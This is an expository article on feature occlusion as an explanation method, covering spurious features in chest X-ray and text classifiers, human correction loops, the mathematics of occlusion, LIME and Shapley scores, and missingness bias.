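# Feature occlusion as an explanation that lets people correct a model's reliance on spurious features

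## Spurious features, masking and human correction

Feature occlusion is a way to find out which parts of an input a machine learning model depends on. A researcher hides one part, such as a patch of an image or a word in a sentence, runs the model again and records how much the prediction changes. Occlusion is one of many feature attribution methods, which score each part of an input, or feature, by its importance to a prediction. If an irrelevant feature gets a high score, a person can mark it and engineers can retrain the model to ignore it.

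Chest radiographs supply the standard example of why anyone would want this. Hospitals leave marks on their X-ray images. Technicians place a metal token in the corner of the picture to tell left from right, scanner software stamps text near the edge, and none of it has any bearing on the lungs. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained neural networks to find pneumonia in radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2% had the pneumonia label, against 1.2% of the NIH images. A model that can tell the two hospitals apart therefore has a good guess at the label before it gets to the lungs. The researchers measured how good. They ranked every image by the pneumonia rate of its hospital, ignoring the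 picture itself, and got an AUC of 0.861. (AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case ranks above a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

The actual network scored 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals, but 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. Tested on each of the original hospitals separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. These separate scores are more informative because recognising the hospital doesn't help when all the images come from the same one.

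Ordinary testing doesn't catch this because held-out test images usually come from the same place as the training images. They carry the same tokens and the same imbalance, so a rule that relies on recognising the hospital works on them too. Zech and colleagues also built training sets that differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. With a 5% rate at both, the network scored 0.739 on its own hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, its score rose to 0.899 on its own hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

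A spurious feature is a part of the input that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper bearing on the task, and relying on one is called a shortcut. Text classifiers take shortcuts too. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The word "Posting", which comes from the message header, appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy was 94.0% on held-out posts but 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. A version without many of the spurious words got 88.6% and 69.0%, so choosing by held-out accuracy would have favored the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

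In medicine the cue is often a trace of earlier treatment. A collapsed lung, for example, is usually treatable with a chest drain, which shows up on the X-ray. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier network with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. For classifiers built on MedCLIP, a newer medical vision-language model, they measured a much smaller gap, 0.840 against 0.812. Large models can still rely on such cues, though. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that one of the top concepts a large model used to separate normal from abnormal radiographs was "wiring", meaning pacemaker wires and ECG leads, which show that a doctor already suspected illness.

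Zech and colleagues did not show that the pneumonia network used the metal token. The heatmaps that highlight the token come from a separate network, which they trained to identify the hospital (it was right on 99.95% of NIH images). The information was therefore available, and the performance figures suggest that the pneumonia network used something like it, but that is an inference. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) makes the same point about current medical models, where being able to decode the hospital from a model's internal representation does not demonstrate a shortcut. Testing whether a model uses a feature requires changing the feature and observing the output.

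### The occlusion score

Write f(x) for the model's output on an input x, for instance the probability of pneumonia. The occlusion score of feature i is the output on the full input minus the output with that feature hidden:

$$s_i(x) = f(x) - f(x \text{ without feature } i)$$

For text, where the hidden feature is usually a word, the same quantity often goes by the name of leave-one-out score.

Suppose a classifier gives a radiograph a pneumonia probability of 0.90. Covering the hospital tag with a grey patch lowers the probability to 0.55, so the tag's score is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35. Covering a cloudy area of lung instead lowers it to 0.80, for a score of 0.10. Covering the shoulder raises it to 0.92, for a score of −0.02, which means the shoulder counted slightly against pneumonia. A radiologist can see that the tag's score is more than three times the lung's and object to the classifier's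 reliance on the tag.

The method needs no access to the model's internals, but it must run the model again for every feature. The Alan Turing Institute's short guide *Occlusion Sensitivity* lists the repeated computation as a drawback, along with the choice of patch size, which can bias the result. Scoring an input "without feature i" also requires choosing a replacement value, such as grey pixels, a blank token or sampled text, and the score can change with that choice.

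### Masking as explanation, and feedback on features

Occlusion was first used to inspect models, not to correct them. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) tested whether an image classifier was locating the object or just using its surroundings. They slid a grey square across photographs and mapped the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the top answer became "tennis ball", because the picture also contained a ball. In a photograph of a car, the most active feature map in the network's fifth layer responded to text on the bodywork, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel, so a feature that is strongly active inside a network doesn't necessarily have a strong influence on its answer.

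In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) found an attention head (a component that weights some parts of the input over others) that focused on corner text in 62% of 200 chest X-rays. When they disabled it in a diagnostic classifier, predictions changed on 4.9% of those images and on 5.2% of the rest. They conclude that other components carry the same signal, but the results are equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that the diagnosis hardly depended on the text.

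Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied the idea to text by erasing words. Their score is the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, rather than the plain difference above. They paid particular attention to negative scores, where the model does better without the word. In "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a strongly positive review, "bonehead" scored −0.82, meaning it pushed the model towards the wrong answer. LIME, a closely related method from Ribeiro and colleagues, hides many random subsets of features, fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs, and uses its weights as importances.

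Feedback on features has a separate, older history. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, had annotators highlight the evidence for each label they gave. Todd Kulesza and colleagues built a later system, EluciDebug, in 2015 for sorting email, and Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, treat it as the start of the field. EluciDebug also showed users the words behind each decision and let them raise or lower those words' weights. This was possible because its classifier, naive Bayes, has a separate weight for each word, which a neural network does not. The weights on display were the model's real parameters, so an explanation could hardly misdescribe it.

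Ribeiro and colleagues avoided this problem by changing the features. Crowd workers looked at LIME explanations for ten documents and struck out words that seemed irrelevant, and the researchers retrained the classifier without those words. Three rounds took each sequence of workers just under 11 minutes in total and improved accuracy on the web pages, which the workers had never seen. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) built the correction into training. Their method takes a mask of irrelevant positions and adds a term to the training loss that shrinks the model's input gradient at those positions. The input gradient is the rate at which the output responds to a tiny change in each input value. They chose gradients partly to avoid the replacement problem, since simulating the removal of a feature requires rules specific to each domain.

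### The correction loop and what it assumes

The combined procedure is now called explanatory interactive learning. The model makes predictions on a batch of inputs, and each prediction comes with an explanation. A person corrects the label, the explanation or both, and the researchers retrain the model and repeat the process. Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues (2025), in *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction*, call the human part the debugging session and the rest the update step. The procedure is useful when a prediction is right for a bad reason, because an annotator who can only correct labels cannot mark the reason as wrong.

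Researchers can update the model by changing its training data or its loss. To change the data, they can add counterexamples, as the CAIPI algorithm does. These are copies of the image with the hospital tag changed and the label kept, so that the tag no longer predicts the label. To change the loss, they can add an explanation penalty like that of Ross and colleagues, which pushes the importance of marked features towards zero.

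Many correction studies used explanations other than occlusion. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) lists gradients, LIME, contextual decomposition and influence functions among the choices in earlier work. A gradient measures how a model's output responds to a very small change in a feature, while an occlusion score measures how it responds when the feature is removed. A model's output can stay almost the same after the small change and still change greatly after the removal. Success with gradients is therefore good evidence that correction can work but only indirect evidence about occlusion, so each result should be reported with the explanation method it used.

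Whatever the method, the loop can fail because the score is unfaithful, the person misjudges relevance, or the update doesn't remove the model's reliance on the spurious feature.

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the model computes, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person. An annotator can see only plausibility. Ross and colleagues write that constraining explanations should change behaviour "if explanations faithfully describe a model's underlying behavior". When they don't, an annotator may approve a model that ignores the lungs, or try to correct one that was already ignoring the lettering on the image. *A Deep Convolutional Neural Network for COVID-19 Detection Using Chest X-Rays* (2020) contains a small example of the second problem. The researchers pasted the letters "L PA" from a healthy patient's image onto a COVID-19 image, and a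 heatmap (from a method that traces the output backwards through the network) marked "PA" as evidence for "normal". But the COVID-19 probability fell only from 99.94% to 99.91%. The probability of "normal" rose by half, from 0.036% to 0.055%, so the letters had some effect, but nowhere near enough to change the diagnosis.

A plausible map also does not guarantee that the prediction is correct. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, measured how strongly heatmaps concentrated on the chest, over 303,768 decisions for each of two models. At the training hospital, that concentration separated correct from wrong positive findings with an AUC of 0.484 for one model and 0.524 for the other, close to the chance level of 0.5. The models' own confidence had an AUC of roughly 0.65. The main maps came from Grad-CAM, which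 combines a network's activations and gradients, so these results do not directly assess occlusion. The study also tested whether the maps tracked correct predictions, not whether they were faithful to the model.

An advantage of occlusion is that it uses the model's real outputs, such as the 0.55 that the classifier returns for the masked image in the worked example. It is less certain what those outputs show about the unmasked image, because the mask itself can shift the prediction, an effect known as missingness bias. Occlusion can also miss redundant cues. If a tag and a token both identify the hospital, hiding either one alone may change nothing, and both get a score near zero. In Zech and colleagues' sample of NIH radiographs, an average of 35.7 out of 49 image regions were each enough for the hospital-naming network to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, so masking a single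 region would be a poor test of whether a model relies on such a cue.

People can easily judge that snow is irrelevant to telling wolves from huskies. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to separate the two by the snow in the background. Of 27 graduate students, 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue before seeing explanations and 25 did afterwards. But *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) cites work in which networks exploited imaging cues that are not obvious to humans, and people can't mark cues they don't notice. Sometimes even experts are unsure whether a cue is relevant. At Mount Sinai, pneumonia was more common in portable scans from inpatient wards than in those from the emergency department (41.1% against 32.8%), so signs of the ward are evidence about the patient, though they don't show the state of the lungs.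 Whether those signs are spurious depends on what the classifier is for.

Retraining can also move a network's reliance to another feature instead of removing it. Li and colleagues saw this in small networks trained to label words, for instance by part of speech, from word vectors (lists of 50 numbers, or dimensions, that each represent a word). One dimension dominated almost every task. When they removed it and retrained, another became dominant. Removing both did not lower accuracy, because the remaining dimensions carried enough of the same information. A pneumonia network retrained without the metal token could similarly come to rely on the scanner's text or the hospital's image compression. The token's occlusion score would then be zero, but the network would still do badly in Indiana.

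## The mathematics of an occlusion score

A researcher computes an occlusion score with one subtraction, but must first choose how to remove features, which output to measure, and how to summarise the effects. *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods that remove features in terms of these three choices. Single occlusion, LIME and Shapley values (a game-theory method for sharing out credit) all fit this scheme. When two of these methods disagree about a hospital tag, comparing their choices helps to find which one is responsible.

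### Removal, output and summary

Take an input x with a set D of features, and let S be the features that stay visible. The simplest way to remove the rest is to put a fixed replacement value r in its place:

$$F(x_S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$$

Here $\bar S$ stands for the hidden features. Some methods blur the hidden part instead, which Covert and colleagues don't count as full removal, since a large, smooth object such as a mountain is still visible after blurring. Others fill the gap with content from other inputs in the dataset and average the model's output over many fillings. The most demanding methods use only fillings that are plausible given the visible part, for example ones produced by a generative model.

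The ranking of features can depend on which model output is measured. If hiding a feature in one image lowers a probability from 0.99 to 0.90, and hiding a feature in another lowers it from 0.60 to 0.50, the drops in probability are 0.09 and 0.10, so the second is slightly larger. The drops in log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) are 2.40 and 0.41, so the first is about six times as large. A researcher can also measure how much hiding a feature increases the model's loss, meaning its error against the true label. A tag that raises the predicted probability of pneumonia then gets a negative score for a healthy patient, because hiding it reduces the loss, and a positive score for a patient with pneumonia.

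Write u(S) for the chosen output when only the features in S are visible. In this notation the occlusion score is

$$a_i = u(D) - u(D \setminus \{i\})$$

One could equally well start with every feature hidden and reveal only feature i, which gives u({i}) − u(∅). LIME and Shapley values also use the masks in between.

### Two tags on one radiograph

A radiograph with two hospital tags, A and B, shows how much the summary matters. Suppose the classifier gives a pneumonia probability of 0.9 with both tags visible and 0.2 with both hidden, while the rest of the image stays visible. These two probabilities don't determine the classifier's output when only one tag is hidden, and the table gives two possibilities.

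| Tags visible | Output if either tag suffices | Output if both tags are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A only | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| B only | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If either tag is enough on its own, hiding A changes nothing because B is still visible, and vice versa. Both occlusion scores are 0, although hiding the two tags together lowers the output by 0.7. The annotator's map therefore highlights neither tag. If a cloudy area of lung scores 0.05, it will be the brightest spot on the map, and the annotator may well approve a classifier that relies mostly on the tags.

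If the high output requires both tags, hiding either one lowers it from 0.9 to 0.2, so each tag scores 0.7. The two scores sum to 1.4, twice the effect of hiding both tags. The annotator sees two very bright tags and will probably mark them, which is correct. But anyone who adds up the scores will conclude that the tags account for more than the entire probability.

Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) illustrate the redundant case with a small network in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged. The gradient is also zero there, so using gradients instead of occlusion doesn't help. Their method, DeepLIFT, compares the input with a reference input and traces the difference back through the network, so it can assign importance even where the gradient is zero. In the opposite case,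 where the output was the smaller of two inputs, one of DeepLIFT's basic rules assigned all the importance to the smaller input, so the researchers added another rule to handle it.

Removing one word at a time can also miss important words in real classifiers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any prediction, so the important words were known. A greedy procedure that removed the most influential words one at a time did much worse on the trees than on the regressions, because changing a single word often had no effect on a tree's prediction. LIME found over 90% of the important words for both kinds of classifier.

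For two tags the remedy is simple: hide each one, then hide both. The quantity to look at is the interaction,

$$u(\{A,B\}) - u(\{A\}) - u(\{B\}) + u(\varnothing)$$

which is −0.7 if either tag suffices and +0.7 if both are needed. A negative interaction points to redundancy and a positive one to features that work only in combination. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) points out that this number is really synergy minus redundancy, so a value near zero can mean that the features don't interact or that the two effects cancel.

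### LIME as a line through many masks

LIME chooses the weights b of its linear model to minimise, over all the masks it tries,

$$\sum_{S} \pi(S)\Big(u(S) - b_0 - \sum_{i \in S} b_i\Big)^2 + \Omega(b)$$

The term in brackets is the difference between the model's output and the linear fit's prediction. The kernel π(S) sets how much each mask counts, usually more for masks that hide little. Ω keeps the explanation short, for example by limiting the number of features with non-zero weights. Ribeiro and colleagues used the kernel exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between the masked and the original input and σ is a width the user picks.

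Two tags give only four masks, so the fit can be done by hand. Without Ω, and with all four masks counted equally, each tag's weight is the average output with the tag visible minus the average output with it hidden. This is 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35 if either tag suffices and 0.55 − 0.2 = 0.35 if both are needed. In both cases an annotator sees two moderately bright tags, which is better than two blanks, but cannot tell whether either tag suffices or both are needed.

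The linear fit is poor. In the redundant case it predicts 1.075 for the unmasked image, which is not a possible probability. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how faithful the linear model is and showing the estimate to the user. That would be a sensible warning here, since the model explains two thirds of the variation in the four outputs. But it explains exactly two thirds in both cases, so the warning doesn't distinguish the two cases either.

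LIME's weights depend on its kernel. If each hidden tag halves the weight of a mask, LIME's weights become 0.23 per tag when either tag suffices and 0.47 per tag when both are needed. If the kernel ignores every mask that hides more than one feature, the weights become 0 and 0.7, which are the single-occlusion scores. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, proved that such a kernel always gives the single-occlusion scores, and that other kernels turn LIME's weights into Shapley values. The kernel width σ therefore partly determines whether an annotator will see redundant tags at all.

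### Shapley values

The Shapley value treats the features as players who join a team one after another. Each feature gets credit for the change in output when it arrives, averaged over every possible order of arrival. For d features,

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\big]$$

Two tags can be added in two orders. If either tag is enough on its own, the first one added raises the output by 0.7 and the second adds nothing. If both are needed, the first adds nothing and the second raises the output by 0.7. Each tag comes first in one order and second in the other, so its average contribution is 0.35 in both cases.

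Shapley values are efficient, meaning that they add up to the total effect (here 0.7), and symmetric, meaning that interchangeable features get equal credit. The tags are interchangeable in both cases and the total is the same, so any method with these two properties must give each tag 0.35 and cannot distinguish the two cases. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* gives the general breakdown for two features, in which each Shapley value is the feature's unique contribution plus half of the redundancy and half of the synergy. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves the redundant case for two identical AI models instead of two tags. Each model gets a credit of 1/2, although either could be dropped without loss.

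An annotator who sees 0.35 on each tag will mark both, which may be enough for finding a shortcut. But the score is misleading as a forecast of what happens when one tag is hidden. Subtracting it gives an output of 0.55, when the actual output would be 0.9 or 0.2. The difference also matters for the correction, because a model with redundant tags can keep using one after a person has marked only the other.

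To distinguish these cases, an explanation has to report more than one number per feature. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) describes n-Shapley values, which add interaction terms for groups of up to n features. Two tags need only one extra number, but a whole image needs one for every pair of patches, which is a lot for a person to review.

### Averaging over the surrounding words

In text, interacting features are often neighbours. Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, give the example of "not interesting". Hiding "interesting" makes a sentiment classifier's output less negative, so the word gets a negative occlusion score because of the "not" beside it.

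Their method, Sampling and Occlusion, replaces the neighbours with other words and averages the occlusion score over the replacements. In their notation s is the classifier's raw score before conversion to a probability, and p is the word or phrase to be scored. A language model trained on the same corpus proposes K alternative contexts c₁, …, c_K for the words around p, and the importance of p is

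$$\phi(p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[\,s(x;\, c_k) - s(x \setminus p;\, c_k)\,\big]$$

where x∖p is the sentence with p replaced by padding tokens. As K grows, the average approaches the expected change in score over sampled surroundings. The researchers used 20 samples and redrew the ten words next to the phrase. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, later used both this score and plain occlusion, which skips the sampling, to correct hate speech classifiers.

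The averaging corrects the score's dependence on one particular set of neighbours, but it does not make the mask more natural, because padding still replaces the phrase itself.

On sentiment data, Jin and colleagues compared word scores with the coefficients of a simple linear classifier, which they took as a measure of each word's general importance. For the language model BERT, the correlation was 0.22 for plain occlusion and 0.63 for Sampling and Occlusion. For an older recurrent network, the correlations were much closer, at 0.65 and 0.72. But a linear coefficient is the same in every sentence, so a method that averages over sentences should match it better, whether or not the method is more faithful to the prediction at hand. For phrases, they compared the scores with people's ratings of how positive or negative each phrase was, and the correlations for BERT were 0.41 and 0.66. Agreement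 with human ratings is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

Sampling can also help with redundancy, and the two-tag example shows how much. Suppose the tags are two hospital codes in a written report, and the sampler replaces code B with something else in a share r of the samples. Code A then scores 0.7r if either code suffices and 0.7(1 − r) if both are needed. When r is one half, both scores are again 0.35. If B lies outside the redrawn window, r is 0 and the result is the same as plain occlusion, so code A scores zero when either code suffices. Jin and colleagues mention this situation, in which evidence elsewhere in a long text already saturates the prediction, and suggest using Shapley values inside the average instead.

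Sampling may cause problems even inside the window, because the sampler learns from the training texts and chooses words that fit with p. If the two codes always appeared together in those texts, a good sampler will put code B back when it is given code A. r becomes smaller as the sampler learns this spurious pattern better.

### The size of the mask and what replaces it

Masking a larger unit is a cruder way to handle interactions, but it sometimes works better. If the two redundant tags are side by side, one patch that covers both gets a score of 0.7, while two smaller patches that cover one tag each get 0. A patch that covers only half of a tag may also get 0, if the other half is enough for the classifier. But if a patch covers the tags and part of a shoulder, an annotator can't tell from its single score which part was responsible. Similarly, hiding the whole phrase "not interesting"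 gives a score for the two words' combined effect, but no score for either word.

Some cues have no location. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone is in every region, so no pattern of visible and hidden regions can represent it. Traces of image compression in a radiograph could be just as hard to capture.

The replacement value matters as much as the size. Take the case where both tags are needed, hide tag A, and assume that anything other than tag A in that corner has the same effect as a blank. Three ways of filling the corner give three different scores:

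- Grey pixels lower the output to 0.2, for a score of 0.7.
- Corners drawn at random from the training images sometimes contain the same tag. If 60% of them do, the average output is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, and the score is 0.28.
- Corners drawn only from images that match the rest of this one, including tag B, will nearly always contain tag A. If 95% do, the average output is 0.865, and the score is about 0.04.

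The classifier and the radiograph are the same each time. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert and colleagues make a strong case for drawing replacements that match the visible part. They prove that averaging over such replacements is the only way of removing features that keeps the model's outputs consistent with the laws of probability and the real distribution of the data. Replacing a feature with its average value approximates this method if the features are independent and the model is linear, but they concede that these assumptions rarely hold. For finding shortcuts, however, the example suggests a reason to be wary of matching replacements. They give tag A almost no score because tag B already implies it in the hospitals' images, even though the classifier needs both tags. Grey pixels reveal that dependence, but they produce an image unlike anything in the training data.

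Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show the same sensitivity with the function x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). With a reference of (0, 0), each input gets half the credit. With a reference of (1, 0), the first input gets none and the second gets all of it, because only the second has changed. The equivalent for the radiograph is to replace the hidden region with the same region of a standard image from the same hospital, which already contains tag A. Hiding A then puts A back, so its score is 0. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions and that researchers should report the reference they used along with the heatmap. Annotators should probably see the reference too.

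### Effect and reason

Hiding a feature and comparing the outputs is a form of reasoning that Covert and colleagues trace to the philosopher John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance. The comparison can show that covering the tag changed the classifier's output, but not why the classifier depends on the tag.

Suppose that covering tag A with a grey patch lowers the pneumonia probability from 0.9 to 0.2. The classifier may use the tag to recognise a hospital where pneumonia is common, or as a sign of a portable scanner and so of a sicker patient. Or the tag may hardly matter, and the probability may fall because the patch resembles something common in images of healthy patients. The score is 0.7 in all three cases. Marking the tag as irrelevant makes sense in the first case and is debatable in the second. In the third, it would correct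 a dependence that isn't there. Telling the cases apart requires further tests, such as putting the tag on images from another hospital or placing the grey patch where there is no tag.

A score of 0 is just as ambiguous. If either tag is enough on its own, the classifier may always be using both, and the zeros only mean that removing one tag alone doesn't change the output.

Sarpong and Commey warn against a related mistake, which is to treat a feature that a prediction is attributed to as a cause in the world. Covering the tag changes the image but not the patient's lungs. The score also doesn't show how the model came to depend on the tag, because it is computed from the trained model and one input. A person has to examine the training data to find out that the tag predicted the label there.

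### The cost of running the model again

Scoring n features by single occlusion takes n extra runs of the model. For a square image 224 pixels wide, cut into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, that is 196 extra runs. Scoring each pixel separately would take 50,176. Among the methods in the framework of Covert and colleagues, only those that remove or add features one at a time need so few runs. Exact Shapley values require the model's output for all 2ⁿ subsets of features. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features, which have more than a million subsets.

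In practice, researchers sample. Ribeiro and colleagues drew 5,000 masks per explanation, which took under three seconds for a random forest on a laptop and about ten minutes for Google's Inception image network. Those times are from 2016, so the number of model runs is a better guide to the computation required. Sampling and Occlusion with 20 contexts takes 40 runs per phrase, because it scores each context with and without the phrase.

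Checking for redundancy quickly increases the number of model runs. Hiding every pair among 196 patches takes another 19,110 runs and still misses any cue that appears in three places. In the NIH radiographs, dozens of regions were each enough to identify the hospital, so a search over pairs would find little.

Long prompts to language models make even single occlusion expensive, because n may be in the tens of thousands. In November 2026, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, showed that under a certain condition the number of model evaluations need not grow with the length of the prompt. Their algorithm estimates all n leave-one-out outputs to an error proportional to ε, with 99% probability, using

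$$O\!\left(\min\left\{n,\ \frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}\right\}\right)$$

evaluations. Leaving aside the constant factor that the O conceals, an ε of 0.01 gives about 215, for a prompt of a thousand tokens or of a hundred thousand. (A token is a word or a piece of one.) They also proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm with the same access to the model can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

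The algorithm gives each token i a setting wᵢ that runs from 0 (fully present) to 1 (deleted), and φ(w) is the measured output, such as the log-probability of a given answer. Near the full prompt, φ can be written as a Taylor series with terms for the tokens' separate effects, for pairs, for triples and so on. The gradient gives the separate effects exactly. For the remaining terms, the algorithm changes all the settings at once in random directions and uses the resulting derivatives to compute a noisy estimate for each token. It then deletes the tokens with the least certain estimates one at a time and measures the result directly.

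This works if the model is stable. Write T⁽ʳ⁾ for the table of all the r-way coefficients and ‖T⁽ʳ⁾‖ for its overall size (the square root of the sum of squares). Stability requires that, for every B > 0 and every r ≥ 1,

$$\|T^{(r)}\| \le \frac{\alpha(B)}{B^r}$$

where α(B) does not grow with the length of the prompt. Higher-order interactions must therefore fade quickly. The condition also limits how many tokens can matter. If α(4) is 1, for example, the squared separate effects add up to at most 1/16, so no more than six tokens can have a separate effect of 0.1 or above. That is roughly why the length of the prompt drops out of the bound: most tokens have effects too small to need a run of their own.

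Each evaluation, however, takes more computation than an ordinary run, because it includes the gradient and higher derivatives along a random direction. The method therefore needs access to the model's internals, which plain occlusion does not. It also needs a way to delete a token gradually, and Liaw and colleagues do this by reducing the attention that the model can pay to it. They note that not every way of doing so will be stable.

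In a small test, they gave Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters, twelve short passages and a question whose answer appeared only in the seventh. Deleting that passage had by far the largest effect. The estimated coefficients of the remaining passages shrank over the first four orders, which is consistent with stability, and the new estimates varied less than those from an earlier sketching method with the same number of samples. The researchers call the experiments "extremely minimal" and say that with twelve passages it may be faster to delete each in turn. The guarantee covers only the leave-one-out values. If two passages had contained the answer, deleting either one might have had almost no effect, and a faster algorithm would have returned the same near-zero scores.

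## Experiments on whether masking reveals what a model uses

An occlusion score combines the effect of losing the covered content with the effect of the mask itself, which is called missingness bias. Several groups have tried to measure this bias and find ways to reduce it.

### Photographs that turn into crossword puzzles

The term missingness bias comes from Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022). *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* compared two classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. One was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. It needs a value for every pixel, so the researchers blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The other was ViT-S, a small vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and turns each one into a token that carries its position. Its later layers accept any number of tokens, so the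 researchers removed a patch by dropping its token.

They removed more and more patches from 10,000 photographs, either in random order or starting with the most or least salient. With half of the patches blacked out at random, many of the ResNet's predictions fell into a few classes unrelated to the photographs, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It classified one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were black. The network was classifying the mask, whose black squares do make a photograph look like a crossword puzzle.

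The ResNet changed its answers quickly even when the least salient patches were blacked out first. By the time a quarter of the image was black, its new answers were mostly unrelated to the original ones. The ViT kept its original answer much longer and usually changed to a related one; its worst answer for the flatworm, for example, was "sea slug".

Jain and colleagues got similar results when they used the average colour of the dataset or random colours instead of black, and when they tested several other convolutional networks. Blurring reduced the bias but left enough of the picture to recognise. Using very large patches also reduced the bias. Dropping tokens does not explain the whole difference between the two classifiers, since the ViT showed much less bias than the ResNet even when the researchers blacked out pixels for both.

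However, a prediction that changes under a mask isn't always a sign of bias. In another test, the researchers blacked out the people in 21,634 photographs and checked whether each classifier still found the same other objects. The ResNet's list of objects changed more than the ViT's. Some of that change could come from reliance on context, because a classifier that uses people as a cue for skateboards should become less sure of the skateboard when the person disappears. The comparison can't separate this effect from a reaction to the black area.

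These experiments also hide far more of the image than single occlusion does. Covering a hospital tag may take only one patch out of 196, and one black square doesn't look much like a crossword. The criticism therefore applies most to LIME and Shapley values, which hide many patches at once. Single occlusion should be less biased, but its scores are often small, so even a small bias can change their order.

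### What the mask does to an explanation

Jain and colleagues then tested the explanations by running LIME with eight mask colours, made by switching red, green and blue fully on or off, and comparing the top patches for all 28 pairs of colours. For the ResNet, the lists overlapped barely more than random lists would. (Two random choices of 20 patches out of 196 have about two patches in common.) Few people would choose bright magenta as a mask, and the lists may overlap more for the colours people ordinarily use. Still, an annotator would have marked different patches depending on the colour, even though the network and the photograph were the same. The ViT's lists matched perfectly, but this isn't evidence that they are faithful, because the ViT's masked patches are dropped as tokens and so have no colour.

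They also used the top-k ablation test, a common check that masks the k patches an explanation ranks highest and records whether the prediction changes. The better the explanation, the fewer patches it should take to change the prediction. They tested each classifier with four explanations: its own, one from a copy trained from a different random start, one from the other architecture, and a random one. On the ResNet, masking changed the predictions at roughly the same rate with all four. On the ViT, its own explanation worked best and the copy's came second, while the ResNet's explanation and the random one had little effect.

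The test can't show that the ResNet's LIME explanations were worthless, because it also blacks out patches. If almost any set of black patches changes the model's answer, a perfect explanation and a random one get the same result. When the researchers retrained the ResNet on images with half of the patches missing, its own explanation did outperform the others. The disagreement between colours is better evidence against the original maps, because it doesn't depend on a second round of masking.

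### The colour and shape of the hole

*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) distinguishes three effects of masking an object in an image: the object's content is removed, a new colour is added, and the outline of the mask becomes visible. Because the outline can reveal the object, a network can still predict "sunglasses" when the mask over a pair of sunglasses has the same shape.

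To measure the effect of the outline, the researchers masked objects along their exact edges and recorded the network's accuracy. Then they cut each mask into four pieces, moved the pieces to opposite corners of the image and measured accuracy again. This kept the amount of black or grey the same, but the mask no longer showed the object's shape. For sunglasses and obelisks, the results showed that the shape of an ordinary black or grey mask was helping the network.

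An occlusion score can therefore err in both directions. A sunglasses-shaped hole keeps the prediction high, so the score understates how much the network relied on the sunglasses. Black masks had the opposite effect on the prairie grouse. The network often mistook it for a black grouse once there was black in the picture, so the prediction fell too far and the score overstated the reliance on whatever the mask covered. Masking a hospital tag could easily cause the first error, since a grey rectangle in the usual corner is itself a sign that the image had a tag.

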